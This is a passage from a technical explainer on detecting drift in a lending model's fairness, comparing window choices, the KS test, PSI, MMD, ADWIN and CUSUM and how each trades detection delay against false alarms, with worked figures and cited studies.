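A window that covers part of a daily or weekly cycle can show a gap that the full cycle doesn't have. Suppose two-thirds of group B's applicants apply during the day, when the model approves 35% of them, and the rest apply in the evening, when it approves 20%. Group A's rate is 30% at all hours. Over a full day, the gap is zero. But a window of only daytime decisions would show a gap of −0.05, and a window of only evening decisions would show 0.10.

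A time-based window of whole days or weeks avoids this by including each part of the cycle once. A count-based window does this only while daily volume is steady. If volume rises from 500 to 600 decisions a day, the last 1,000 decisions cover one and two-thirds days, and the share of evening applicants depends on when the lender measures it.

Seasonal changes in volume also affect precision. If the lender makes 1,000 decisions a day in December and 200 a day in January, a seven-day window has a margin of 0.036 in December and 0.080 in January. A count-based window keeps a steady margin only while group B's share stays at 10%. If the share fell to 5%, a 1,000-decision window would contain 50 decisions about group B, and its margin would rise from 0.095 to 0.13.

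For demographic parity, windows of whole weeks are usually better, provided that the lender recalculates the margin from the actual group counts each time. The lender could also extend the window a week at a time until it contains enough decisions about group B. Neither approach removes an annual cycle, which a window shorter than a year can't average out.

### Overlapping windows

A lender with a 30-day window might take a reading every day. Today's window and yesterday's share 29 of their 30 days, so if nothing has changed and volume is steady, the correlation between the two readings is 29/30, or about 0.97. In general, readings from two windows of W decisions that end s decisions apart have a correlation of 1 − s/W, which reaches zero when the windows no longer overlap.

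A gap that is high by chance therefore tends to stay high for days, and a year of daily readings includes only about 12 whose windows don't overlap.

An event can also move the reading twice, once when it enters the window and again when it leaves. If a data fault led the model to refuse all 50 applicants from group B on one day, the group's 30-day approval rate would drop by about one point, stay there for 30 days, and then rise when the bad day left the window, even though nothing had changed that day.

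### A score for each decision

Many change detectors track the mean of a single stream of numbers, whereas the parity gap is a difference between two rates. The lender can convert one into the other by giving each decision a score, z:

- For an applicant from group A: z = (D − r)/π_A
- For an applicant from group B: z = −(D − r)/π_B

D is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, r is a reference approval rate, and π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of applicants. Dividing by the share makes up for how often each group appears, so the average score is (r_A − r) − (r_B − r) = r_A − r_B, which is the gap. With r = 0.30 and shares of 90% and 10%, the lender's scores are:

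| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.78 | −0.33 |
| Group B | −7 | 3 |

If group B's approval rate falls to 20%, its applicants' average score is 0.2 × (−7) + 0.8 × 3 = 1. Group B makes up a tenth of the stream and group A's average stays at zero, so the overall mean rises from 0 to 0.10.

The reference rate r cancels out when the shares are right, but it can reduce the error when they are wrong. If group B's share doubles to 20% and the lender keeps dividing by 10%, the mean stays at zero as long as both groups' approval rates equal r. With r set to zero, the same change would move the mean to −0.33, even though the gap was still zero. If both approval rates also rose to 40%, the mean would move to −0.11 even with r at 0.30, so the lender still has to keep the shares up to date.

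When the true gap is zero, the variance of the score is 0.21/0.9 + 0.21/0.1 = 2.33, so averaging 1,000 scores gives a standard error of 0.048, the same as before. But the scores range from −7 to 3, and some detectors are designed for values between 0 and 1. Rescaling the scores to that range turns a gap of 0.10 into a shift of only 0.01.

A detector that relies only on the range will also set its error margin far too wide. Hoeffding's inequality, a common bound on the error in an average of bounded values, gives a 95% margin of 0.43 for 1,000 of these scores, while the margin based on their actual variance is 0.095. To track parity when group B is small, the lender needs a detector that uses the variance.

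## How do window-based detectors decide that traffic has changed?

Most window-based detectors compare recent data with earlier data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, divide the work into four steps, which at the lender might look like this:

1. Choose two windows, such as the first 30 days after release and the last seven days.
2. Summarise each window, for example by the share of applicants in each income band.
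3. Measure the difference between the two summaries.
4. Compare that difference with a threshold.

The fourth step is necessary because a raw difference can't be interpreted on its own. A distance of 0.05 may be ordinary noise in a window of 50 applicants but strong evidence of change in a window of 5,000. Many detectors therefore base the threshold on the differences that chance alone would produce.

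### A reference that stays put or moves along

A fixed reference window stays the same until the operator resets it. A sliding reference window moves with the current one, so the lender would compare each 30-day period with the 30 days before it. *STUDD* (2021), which proposes a detector that works without outcomes, illustrates both designs.

A detector with a sliding reference can miss slow drift. Suppose group B's approval rate falls by one point a month for ten months. Each 30-day window holds about 1,500 decisions about group B, so the 95% margin for the difference between two such windows is about 3.3 points. A one-point fall will rarely produce an observed difference that large, so the lender may get no alarm during the entire ten-point fall. With a fixed reference, the expected difference would exceed the margin in the fourth month.

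A fixed reference makes every seasonal swing look like drift, and it goes out of date when the lender deliberately changes its market. Chance errors in the reference also persist. If the lender happened to approve 32% of group B in the first month when the true rate was 30%, every later comparison is off by two percentage points.

One compromise is a reference that grows as new data arrive, but the choice of reference always affects the result. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) even argues that perceived drift is a product of windowing.

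### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the distributions of one numerical feature, such as income. For any income x, let F(x) be the share of applicants in a window who earn x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two windows' shares:

- D = largest value of |F_reference(x) − F_current(x)| over all x
- Threshold at the 5% level ≈ 1.36 × √(1/m + 1/n), for windows of m and n cases

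In the earlier example of a large employer closing, the high-income share fell by 25 points in group B but by only 2.5 points among all applicants, which gives an overall D of 0.025. With 15,000 applicants in the reference window and 3,500 in the current week, the threshold is also about 0.025, so a weekly test would miss the change about half the time. The resulting parity gap of 0.10 would be about twice its margin of error in the same week. A KS test on group B's incomes alone would easily detect the change, because D would be 0.25 and the threshold 0.08.

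The KS test is also weak at detecting changes at the extremes of a distribution. If the share of applicants with very high debts doubled from 1% to 2%, D might be only 0.01.

### The population stability index

Banks more often use the population stability index, or PSI. The lender divides a feature or score into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin. If p is a bin's share in the reference window and q its share in the current one, then:

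- PSI = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

Each term is zero when the two shares are equal and positive otherwise. This is the calculation for group B's incomes after the employer closes:

| Income | p | q | q − p | ln(q/p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.173 |
| Low | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.405 | 0.101 |
| Total (PSI) | | | | | 0.275 |

Banks commonly read a PSI below 0.10 as little change, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything higher as a material change that may require a new model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. By this standard, group B's incomes have changed materially. But the same event gives all applicants together a PSI of 0.0025, a fortieth of the lowest cut-off.

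PSI also misses movement within a bin. If one bin covers scores from 0.75 to 0.85, the scores of a group of applicants could fall from 0.81 to 0.79 without changing the PSI. The lender, whose threshold is 0.80, would start refusing all of them.

### PSI when nothing has changed

The usual cut-offs ignore sample size. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that practitioners use them without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes. Those rates are not hard to estimate. If nothing has changed and the windows are large enough, chance alone gives PSI this distribution:

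- PSI ≈ (1/m + 1/n) × a chi-square variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of bins

The average of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom. With 10 bins and a very large reference window, the average PSI is therefore 9/n, and it exceeds 16.9/n in 5% of windows. A window of 50 cases has an average PSI of 0.18 even when nothing has changed.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how this affects a daily monitor. The experiment ran for 30 simulated days on a standard census dataset with 14 features. Singh drew each day's cases at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The monitor computed PSI over 10 bins with equal numbers of reference cases and used the common alarm threshold of 0.2. The table compares Singh's counts, averaged over five runs, with the chi-square formula's predictions, assuming the features are independent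 and any one of them can trigger the day's alarm.

| Cases a day | Average PSI by the formula | Chance that one feature exceeds 0.2 | Predicted alarm days | Singh's alarm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 35% | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.8% | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.01 | 1.6 |

The formula explains the result at 50 cases a day, but not the results for larger batches. Part of the difference is because the formula underestimates how often PSI is large in small samples. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 100 cases in 10 equal bins, PSI reached 0.25 about 0.9% of the time, while the formula gives 0.3%. That gap is too small to explain why there were 29 alarm days rather than seven.

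Rare categories are a more likely cause, since some of the features are categorical. A category with 2% of the reference cases has a 13% chance of being absent from a batch of 100. PSI then requires the logarithm of zero, which software often avoids by replacing the zero with a tiny share such as 0.0001. With that replacement, one absent category adds about 0.11 to the PSI, and two are enough for an alarm. Singh doesn't state how the software handled empty bins or how the 14 features combined into one daily alarm, so this explanation is uncertain. If rare categories are the cause, Singh's finding that PSI settles down above roughly 200 cases may not carry over to data with different categories.

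*Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) recommends using the chi-square formula only with at least 400 cases in the smaller window and at least five expected cases in every bin. The lender would need eight days of data to monitor group B's features this way. With 400 current cases, 1,500 reference cases and 10 bins, the 5% threshold would be 0.054, far below the customary 0.2.

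They also examine a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each window with the average of the two, so it can be calculated even when a bin is empty in only one of them. It is slightly less sensitive than PSI in small samples. When they shifted a normal distribution by a quarter of a standard deviation, it detected the change 27% of the time with 200 cases in each window, and PSI 32%. With 1,000 cases in each, both detected it about 96% of the time.

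The chance of crossing a fixed cut-off also depends on sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a moderate shift with a true PSI of 0.1. With 10 bins, the measured PSI reached a cut-off of 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 cases, but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the result at 500 cases as a failure to detect the shift, though it is a failure only if a shift of that size is worth acting on.

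A threshold from the chi-square formula has the opposite weakness, flagging trivial changes when the window is very large. Potgieter and colleagues therefore ask the operator to first choose the largest tolerable shift in any category. Their test signals that the model needs rebuilding only when the data are hard to reconcile with a shift within that limit. This applies the logic of a level test to changes in the inputs.

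### Maximum mean discrepancy

The KS test and PSI usually check one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose the lender's applicants with high debts used to have high incomes and now have low ones, while the overall distributions of income and debt stay the same. Both measures would be near zero, even though the model might now refuse many more people.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole cases. It relies on a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two cases. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

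- k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²)
- MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two applicants' features. The kernel equals 1 for identical applicants and approaches 0 for very different ones, and σ determines how quickly it falls with distance. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each window and 0.55 across the two windows, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.10 = 0.10.

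To set the threshold, the detector can shuffle the cases between the two windows many times and recalculate MMD² after each shuffle. It raises an alarm if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. Yang's monitoring service does this with 200 shuffles and a faster approximation of the kernel. In tests on artificial embeddings (lists of numbers like those that represent text inside a model), the service detected all the simulated shifts at the standard kernel width. It raised false alarms in 5 to 8.5% of tests.

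MMD with a Gaussian kernel can miss a large change in one feature, although in theory it can detect any change in the inputs given enough data. Singh gradually raised the ages in the census data by up to 20 years, with what appear to be 200 cases a day. The KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days after the drift began and PSI on 84%, but MMD never did. The dataset includes a survey weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh doesn't mention putting the features on a common scale. If the raw values went into the kernel, the distance between two people would depend almost entirely on that weight, so adding 20 years to someone's age would barely change it.

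A test at the 5% level should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but Singh's KS test averaged 0.4 or fewer at every batch size. It was probably running at a stricter level than the stated 5%, so its false-alarm counts can't be compared fairly with those of the other detectors.

### ADWIN

The methods described so far require the operator to choose a window length, and the best choice depends on the size and speed of a change that hasn't happened yet. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts the length automatically. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007). ADWIN triggered the recalibration of the veterans' surgical models.

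ADWIN monitors the average of a stream of numbers between 0 and 1. Each time a number arrives, it does the following:

1. It adds the number to the window, which has no fixed length.
2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point, and compares the two averages.
3. If the averages differ by more than a cut threshold at any split, it signals a change and drops the oldest data.
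4. It repeats the test on the remaining data until no split exceeds the threshold.

While the average is stable, the window keeps growing and the estimate becomes more precise. After a change, the window shrinks. For an older part of n₀ numbers and a newer part of n₁, the cut threshold is:

- ε = √[ln(4n/δ)/(2h)], where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/h = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The operator chooses δ, which limits the chance of a false alarm. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and the n inside the logarithm corrects for testing many splits.

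Suppose the lender runs ADWIN on group B's approvals, counting 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, with δ at 0.002. After 60 days the window holds 3,000 decisions with an approval rate of 30%, and then the rate falls to 20%. Ten days later, the window has 500 new decisions. For a split at the point where the rate fell, the threshold is 0.136 but the expected difference is only 0.10, so ADWIN would usually keep the whole window. By 22 days after the fall, the window has 1,100 new decisions, the threshold has dropped to 0.099, and ADWIN starts to cut.

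The first cut may be small, because dropping old decisions shortens the older part of the window and raises the threshold again. ADWIN drops more of them as new decisions arrive, but once only about 800 remain, the threshold can't fall below 0.10, so some may stay in the window for a long time.

Storing every number and testing every split would be slow, so the practical version of ADWIN compresses the window into buckets. Each bucket records how many numbers it covers and summary figures such as their total. The newest buckets cover one number each. When there are too many buckets of one size, typically more than five, ADWIN merges the two oldest of that size into a bucket twice as large. A window of a million numbers then needs only about 90 buckets. ADWIN tests only the splits between buckets, so it can locate a recent change more precisely than an old one.

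Bifet and Gavaldà prove two guarantees, which assume that the numbers are independent:

- If the true average has been constant throughout the window, the chance that ADWIN shrinks the window at a given step is at most δ.
- If the true averages on the two sides of some split differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part, or to something shorter, with probability at least 1 − δ.

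The first guarantee is pointwise, so at 50 decisions a day and a δ of 0.002, it would allow a false alarm about every ten days. The real rate should be much lower because the threshold is very conservative, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

The same caution causes trouble with the rescaled parity scores from the previous section. In the original units, the threshold would never fall below about 0.18 with 60 days of history, so ADWIN would not be expected to detect a parity gap of 0.10 however long it lasted. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a threshold that uses the variance σ² of the data in the window:

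- ε = √[(2/h) × σ² × ln(2n/δ)] + [2/(3h)] × ln(2n/δ)

With this version, the expected gap would reach the threshold after about 15,000 decisions, or 30 days.

ADWIN is better suited to slow drift than a sliding reference because it keeps old data in the window until the accumulated difference triggers a cut. But it monitors only an average, so it would miss a rise in morning approvals that was offset by an equal fall in the evening.

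### Which detectors need outcomes

ADWIN can run on approvals or, once the lender has outcomes, on the model's errors. *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (2022) describes the original version as comparing a fixed model's output with true labels. Many other detectors work only by making this comparison.

| What the detector monitors | Examples | Needs outcomes? |
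|---|---|---|
| Features or scores | KS test, PSI, MMD, D3 | No |
| The model's errors | EDDM, EWMA, FTDD | Yes |
| Any stream of numbers | ADWIN, KSWIN | Only if the numbers are errors |

D3 trains a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and raises an alarm if that classifier succeeds. EDDM tracks the number of cases between successive errors, EWMA tracks an error rate that gives recent cases more weight, and FTDD uses Fisher's exact test to compare errors in a recent and an older window. KSWIN applies the KS test to two windows. When the data only record whether each prediction was right or wrong, the test statistic D is the difference between the two windows' error rates.

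In *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) instead use the model's confidence in its predictions. They compare the distribution of confidence in each production window with a baseline, using a KS test or a t-test. This method needs neither outcomes nor inputs, and it can detect a change in any feature that affects confidence, but the change must be fairly large. In one test, they left a class of images out of training and then gradually added it to the production data. The detector identified the drift only once the new class made up 7% of the images.

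No detector that lacks outcomes can find pure concept drift, such as the effect of rising rents in the earlier example.

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, evaluated 15 methods, nearly all of which need outcomes. They used six artificial data streams, each with 40,000 cases and three known changes, and two real streams from an electricity market and a computer network. After each alarm, they retrained a simple classifier on recent cases. They judged the detector by the classifier's AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones. Among the five detectors that check whether errors stay within control limits, FTDD did best on sudden changes but worst on the real data, while EWMA and EDDM were the most consistent.

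This is indirect evidence about detection, because frequent retraining can help even when the alarms are false. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that ordinary models without a drift detector often did better than models with one. On the same electricity data, a simple classifier was right 76.3% of the time without a detector and 82.3% with ADWIN. A rule that repeated the last outcome was right 84.8% of the time. The lender's outcomes arrive months late, so it couldn't use that rule or retrain after every alarm, as in these experiments.

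## How does window length trade detection delay against false alarms?

A detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but an infinite detection delay. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023) use this example in *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* to show why neither measure means much alone. Any real detector will have some false alarms and some delay. With a moving average, the operator balances the two by choosing the window length and the alarm threshold.

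The scores from the earlier section turn the lender's parity gap into the average of a single stream. When the true gap is zero, a score has variance σ² = 2.33, so σ is about 1.53. The delay then follows in four steps:

1. The average of the last W scores has a standard error of σ/√W. The lender raises an alarm when the average exceeds h standard errors, or hσ/√W.
2. The true gap changes from 0 to δ. After k more decisions, k of the W scores in the window reflect the change, so the expected average is kδ/W.
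3. The expected average reaches the threshold when kδ/W = hσ/√W, which gives a delay of k = hσ√W/δ.
4. The window can't contain more than W changed scores. The expected average therefore reaches the threshold only if W is at least (hσ/δ)².

With h = 3.5, the lender needs these windows:

| Change | σ² | Shortest window | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap rises from 0 to 0.20 | 2.33 | 715 | 1.4 |
| Gap rises from 0 to 0.10 | 2.33 | 2,860 | 6 |
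| Gap rises from 0 to 0.05 | 2.33 | 11,400 | 23 |
| Overall approval rate falls from 30% to 29% | 0.21 | 25,700 | 51 |

The last row shows the fall in overall approvals when the large employer closed and the gap was 0.10. A lender that monitored only its overall approval rate would need nine times as much data to notice the same event.

A window longer than necessary also slows detection, because old scores dilute the new ones. With W = 10,000, the threshold is 0.053 instead of 0.10, but the gap of 0.10 still takes about 5,350 decisions to detect, nearly twice as many as with the shortest window.

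### The effect of noise on the delay

This derivation follows the expected average and ignores noise. The measured average fluctuates around the rising expected value, so it tends to first cross the threshold on an upward fluctuation. When the window is well above the minimum length, this shortens the mean delay by about σ²/δ². For W = 10,000 and a gap of 0.10, the mean delay is about 5,110 decisions, only 4% less than the simple formula gives. The spread in individual delays is much larger than this correction, with a standard deviation of about 1,500 decisions, or three days.

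Noise matters more at the shortest window. After 2,860 decisions, the expected average is exactly at the threshold, so the measured average is above the threshold only half the time. Sometimes it will have crossed earlier and fallen back, which raises the chance of an alarm within one window length to about 61%. The other 39% of alarms come later, so the mean delay is about 3,100 decisions instead of 2,860.

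The exact window length isn't critical. With a window of 4,000 decisions, detecting the same gap would take about 3,300 decisions on average, and false alarms would be about 40% further apart.

### Checking after every decision

Suppose the lender checks its moving average only once per window, so that no two readings share data. If nothing has changed, the chance that a reading exceeds 3.5 standard errors is 0.00023, so a false alarm occurs about once every 4,300 windows. A lender that checks after every decision has many more chances of a false alarm, although successive readings are almost identical.

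The theory of Gaussian maxima, which describes how high a random curve is likely to climb, shows how much this costs. Xie and Xie (2017), in *Sequential detection of low-rank changes using extreme eigenvalues*, give an approximation for any roughly normal statistic whose correlation falls in proportion to the distance between readings. Overlapping windows fit this description, as the earlier section showed, so the formula applies directly:

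- Average run length, in windows ≈ 1/[h × φ(h) × v]

Here φ(h) is the height of the standard normal curve at h, which is 0.00087 at h = 3.5. The factor v corrects for the average moving in small steps, which can skip a peak that a continuous curve would have reached. The correction raises the average run length (ARL) from 327 windows to about 338 for W = 10,000 and 347 for W = 2,860.

Simulations support this kind of calculation. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) reports a simulated average run length (ARL) of 24,131 observations for a window of 50 with h = 3.5. A more elaborate approximation gives 23,918, and Xie and Xie's formula gives about 25,000. These are about 480 to 500 window lengths, more than the lender's figure because the steps are coarser in a short window.

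So checking after every decision makes false alarms only about 13 times as frequent as checking separate windows, even though it adds thousands of readings. The ratio is roughly h², because the chance of exceeding h at a single reading is close to φ(h)/h.

Checking once a day is a reasonable compromise. For W = 10,000, it raises the average run length (ARL) to about 630 windows and adds less than a day to the delay. If the lender also wants an alarm when the gap favours group B, it needs a second threshold in that direction, which halves the ARL.

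The threshold h has a much larger effect on false alarms than on delay. This table uses the shortest window for a gap of 0.10 and assumes a check after every decision:

| h | Window | Decisions between false alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,100 | 160,000 | 11 months |
| 3.5 | 2,860 | 990,000 | 5.4 years |
| 4 | 3,730 | 7.4 million | 40 years |

Raising h from 3 to 4 makes the window 78% longer and reduces the false alarm rate by a factor of about 45. The time until a false alarm varies widely around its average. With an average run length (ARL) of 5.4 years, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is still about 17%.

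The normal approximation is also imperfect for these scores. An approval in group B scores −7, much further from zero than any other score, so the average has a longer tail on the negative side. At W = 2,860, false alarms about a disadvantage for group B are perhaps a quarter rarer than the approximation predicts, and false alarms about an advantage are correspondingly more common.

### How CUSUM works

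CUSUM doesn't need a window. Instead of averaging recent scores, it asks after each decision whether that decision was more likely under a gap of δ or under no gap, and adds the answer to a running total. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive it from the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the same data under two hypotheses. For a score z with a normal distribution, each decision adds:

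- (δ/σ²) × (z − δ/2)

CUSUM resets a negative total to zero and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold b. A lender that wants to detect a gap of 0.10 would add these amounts:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +0.031 | −0.016 |
| Group B | −0.302 | +0.126 |

While both groups' approval rates are 30%, the amounts average −0.0021 per decision, so the total keeps drifting back to zero. If group B's rate falls to 20%, the amounts average +0.0021 and the total starts to climb. Resetting at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a negative total that a later change would first have to cancel. It also selects the most likely starting point for the change, because the total always equals the largest sum of evidence over any stretch that ends now.

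The average drift after a change is I = δ²/(2σ²), which measures how much evidence each decision carries. If the evidence accumulates smoothly, the ARL and the delay are:

- ARL = (e^b − b − 1)/I
- Delay = (b − 1 + e^−b)/I

The first formula grows exponentially because a false alarm requires the total to climb from zero to b against the drift. Wang and Xie show that when nothing has changed, each climb has at most an e^−b chance of reaching b before falling back to zero, so a false alarm takes at least e^b climbs on average. After a real change, the total rises steadily, so the delay is roughly proportional to b. Adding 1 to the lender's threshold would reduce the false alarm rate by a factor of about 2.7 and lengthen the delay by only 1/I, or 467 decisions.

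The formulas become inaccurate when single observations carry a lot of evidence, because the total then jumps well past the threshold. In one of Noonan's examples, the average shifts by a full standard deviation and b is 4.39. The simple formula gives an ARL of 150, simulation gives 500, and a formula that allows for the overshoot gives 498. The lender's gap of 0.10 is only 0.065 standard deviations, so overshoot changes its ARL by about 8%.

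### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 for industrial quality control, and Lorden first proved that it was close to optimal in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes the criterion, which compares worst-case expected delays among detectors whose ARL is at least some chosen value. The worst case covers every possible time of change and every possible run of data before it, including runs that happen to suggest no change.

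Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal to first order as the required ARL grows. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines this to mean that the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay approaches one. In 1986, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for any ARL.

The proofs assume independent observations, a permanent change, and exact knowledge of the distributions before and after it. The lender knows neither distribution exactly, and δ is a guess about a future event.

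The best procedure also depends on how delay is measured. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for all possible starting points of the change instead of picking the largest. It is optimal for the average delay in detecting a change that comes long after monitoring began, with the detector restarting after each false alarm. Noonan notes that for very small shifts, CUSUM does noticeably better on Lorden's criterion and Shiryaev-Roberts does noticeably better on this average delay, while the two hardly differ for large shifts.

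### CUSUM and the moving average at the same false-alarm rate

A fair comparison of the moving average and the CUSUM requires equal average run lengths (ARLs). The moving average with W = 2,860 has an ARL of about 990,000 decisions. To match it, a CUSUM designed for a gap of 0.10 needs a threshold of 7.67. Its delay is 3,110 decisions, almost the same as the moving average's 3,100.

This slightly understates CUSUM's performance, since 3,110 is the delay in the worst case, when the total is at zero as the change begins. Averaged over the positions where the total might be, the delay is about 2,880. Even so, a moving average does almost as well if its window suits the size of the change. With W = 10,000, it is clearly slower, taking an average of 5,110 decisions to detect the gap. CUSUM with the same ARL, about 3.4 million decisions, would take at most 3,680 on average.

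Few lenders know in advance how large a gap will be. The next table shows how a wrong guess affects the average delay, measured in decisions. All three detectors have an ARL of about 990,000.

| Detector | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.10 | Gap of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, W = 2,860 | about 16,000 | 3,100 | 1,370 |
| CUSUM designed for 0.10 | 13,700 | 3,110 | 1,140 |
| CUSUM designed for 0.05 | 9,880 | 3,710 | 1,640 |

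Designing CUSUM for the smaller gap seems the better choice here. That version detects a gap of 0.05 about eight days sooner than the version designed for 0.10, and larger gaps only about a day later. CUSUM is very slow to detect a gap of less than half the design value, because the total then tends to fall and can reach the threshold only through random variation. The version designed for 0.10 would take about 51,000 decisions, or more than three months, to detect a gap of 0.03.

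The moving average can also be the better detector when a change is temporary. If a data fault lasts only a week, an alarm is less useful after it ends, so the chance of detecting the fault in time matters more than the average delay. Noonan compared the methods on simulated shifts lasting 10 and 20 observations, with the ARL set at 500 for each. A moving sum had the highest chance of detection when its window was the same length as the shift. When the lengths differed too much, it lost this advantage, and a version that searched over a range of window lengths did better.

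### A shortcut that fails for small shifts

Textbooks often summarise the trade-off in one line. For a large required ARL, the best possible delay is approximately log(ARL)/I, where log is the natural logarithm. Wang and Xie give this as a theoretical lower bound that becomes accurate as the ARL tends to infinity. It is a poor guide for a lender:

| Shift | log(ARL)/I | CUSUM formula |
|---|---|---|
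| Gap of 0.05 | 25,800 | 9,880 |
| Gap of 0.10 | 6,440 | 3,110 |
| One standard deviation | 28 | 24 |

For both parity gaps, the supposed lower bound is more than twice the delay that CUSUM achieves, because the threshold b depends on the ARL multiplied by I and the shortcut leaves out I. This makes little difference for a large shift, but for a gap of 0.10, log(I) is about −6 and log(ARL) is about 14, so the omitted term is nearly half the size of the one that remains. The omission would stop mattering only at an extremely large ARL. The lender should use the full formula, or it might conclude that useful monitoring is impossible.

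### When the size of the change is unknown

One remedy is to run several windows at once. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) uses simulated data to show that a moving sum quickly detects a change of the size that suits its window but can miss a smaller one, and that lengthening the window to catch the smaller change delays detection of the larger. A short window also helps when changes are close together. *Multiscale change point detection via gradual bandwidth adjustment in moving sum processes* (2021) points out that a long window may span two changes, which can bias the estimate or hide both. If a parity gap opens for two weeks and then reverses for two, a 30-day average could stay close to zero.

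The lender might run three windows at once, of 715, 2,860 and 11,400 decisions, to suit gaps of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. More windows mean more false alarms, and the shortest window causes most of them because its decisions are replaced fastest. With h = 3.5 for all three, a false alarm would come about every 200,000 decisions, or 13 months. To restore the original 5.4 years between false alarms, with each window causing a third of them, the lender could set h at about 4.2 for the shortest window, 3.8 for the middle one and 3.4 for the longest. Each change would then take a little longer to detect than with a single window suited to it, but the lender wouldn't have to guess which length to use.

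An exponentially weighted average moves a fraction λ of the way towards the new score after each decision, so old scores lose influence gradually. A single bad day therefore doesn't cause a second jump, as it would on leaving a sliding window. The average has the same standard error as a window of about 2/λ decisions, but gives the newest score twice the weight it would have in that window. This makes the average fluctuate faster, and Xie and Xie's formula implies about twice as many false alarms at the same h. A single λ also suits some sizes of change better than others.

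Adaptive CUSUM estimates the size of the shift from recent data and uses that estimate in the CUSUM formula in place of a fixed δ. Wang and Xie describe versions that compute the estimate with exponential weighting or a short window. The window can be short because estimating a shift roughly takes fewer observations than accumulating convincing evidence of it.

The most thorough approach is the window-limited likelihood ratio. After each decision, it considers every possible starting point for a change within the last w decisions. For a starting point k decisions ago, it computes the average score since then, m, and the evidence for a shift of that size:

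- Evidence = k × m²/(2σ²)

The method raises an alarm if the largest of these values exceeds a threshold. This amounts to running every window length up to w at once with the same h. Wang and Xie credit Lai and Shan with the proof that the method is asymptotically optimal if w is at least log(ARL)/I, with I calculated for the smallest shift worth detecting. For the lender, with an ARL of 990,000 and a smallest gap of 0.05, that minimum is 25,800 decisions, or 52 days. This calculation uses the same shortcut as before, so the window is probably longer than necessary. At 500 decisions a day, 25,800 simple calculations per decision still take a computer very little time.

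Very short windows are a more practical problem, because the formula assumes that averages are normal and the average of only a few of the lender's scores isn't. A single approval in group B lies 4.6 standard deviations below zero, so a two-sided version with h = 3.5 would raise an alarm at every group B approval. A one-sided version would avoid that but would raise an alarm whenever the lender refused four group B applicants in a row, which happens by chance about once in 42,000 decisions. The lender can prevent both kinds of false alarm by ignoring starting points less than, say, 500 decisions ago, but it would then react more slowly to a sudden, severe fault.

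### Setting the threshold by replay

Instead of relying on a formula, the operator can replay recorded traffic from a period without drift and count the alarms. A lender could do it like this:

1. Take two or three months of decisions in which it has found no sign of a change.
2. Draw whole days from that period at random, with replacement, and join them into an artificial year.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
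4. Run the detector on each artificial year with a range of thresholds.
5. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit.

Replay uses the real distribution of scores, so it accounts for skewed data, several windows running at once, and other features that make the formulas inaccurate.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use replay to monitor a safety classifier that passes or blocks a language model's prompts and responses. Their monitor counts the items on which the classifier is probably wrong and runs a CUSUM on those counts. They generate 4,000 artificial streams of 19,000 items each from the first 2,000 items, which are free of drift. Because the error rate in those 2,000 items is only an estimate, they draw a new plausible value of the rate for each group of ten streams. A group fails if any of its streams raises an alarm, and they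 accept a set of thresholds if no more than 30% of the groups fail.

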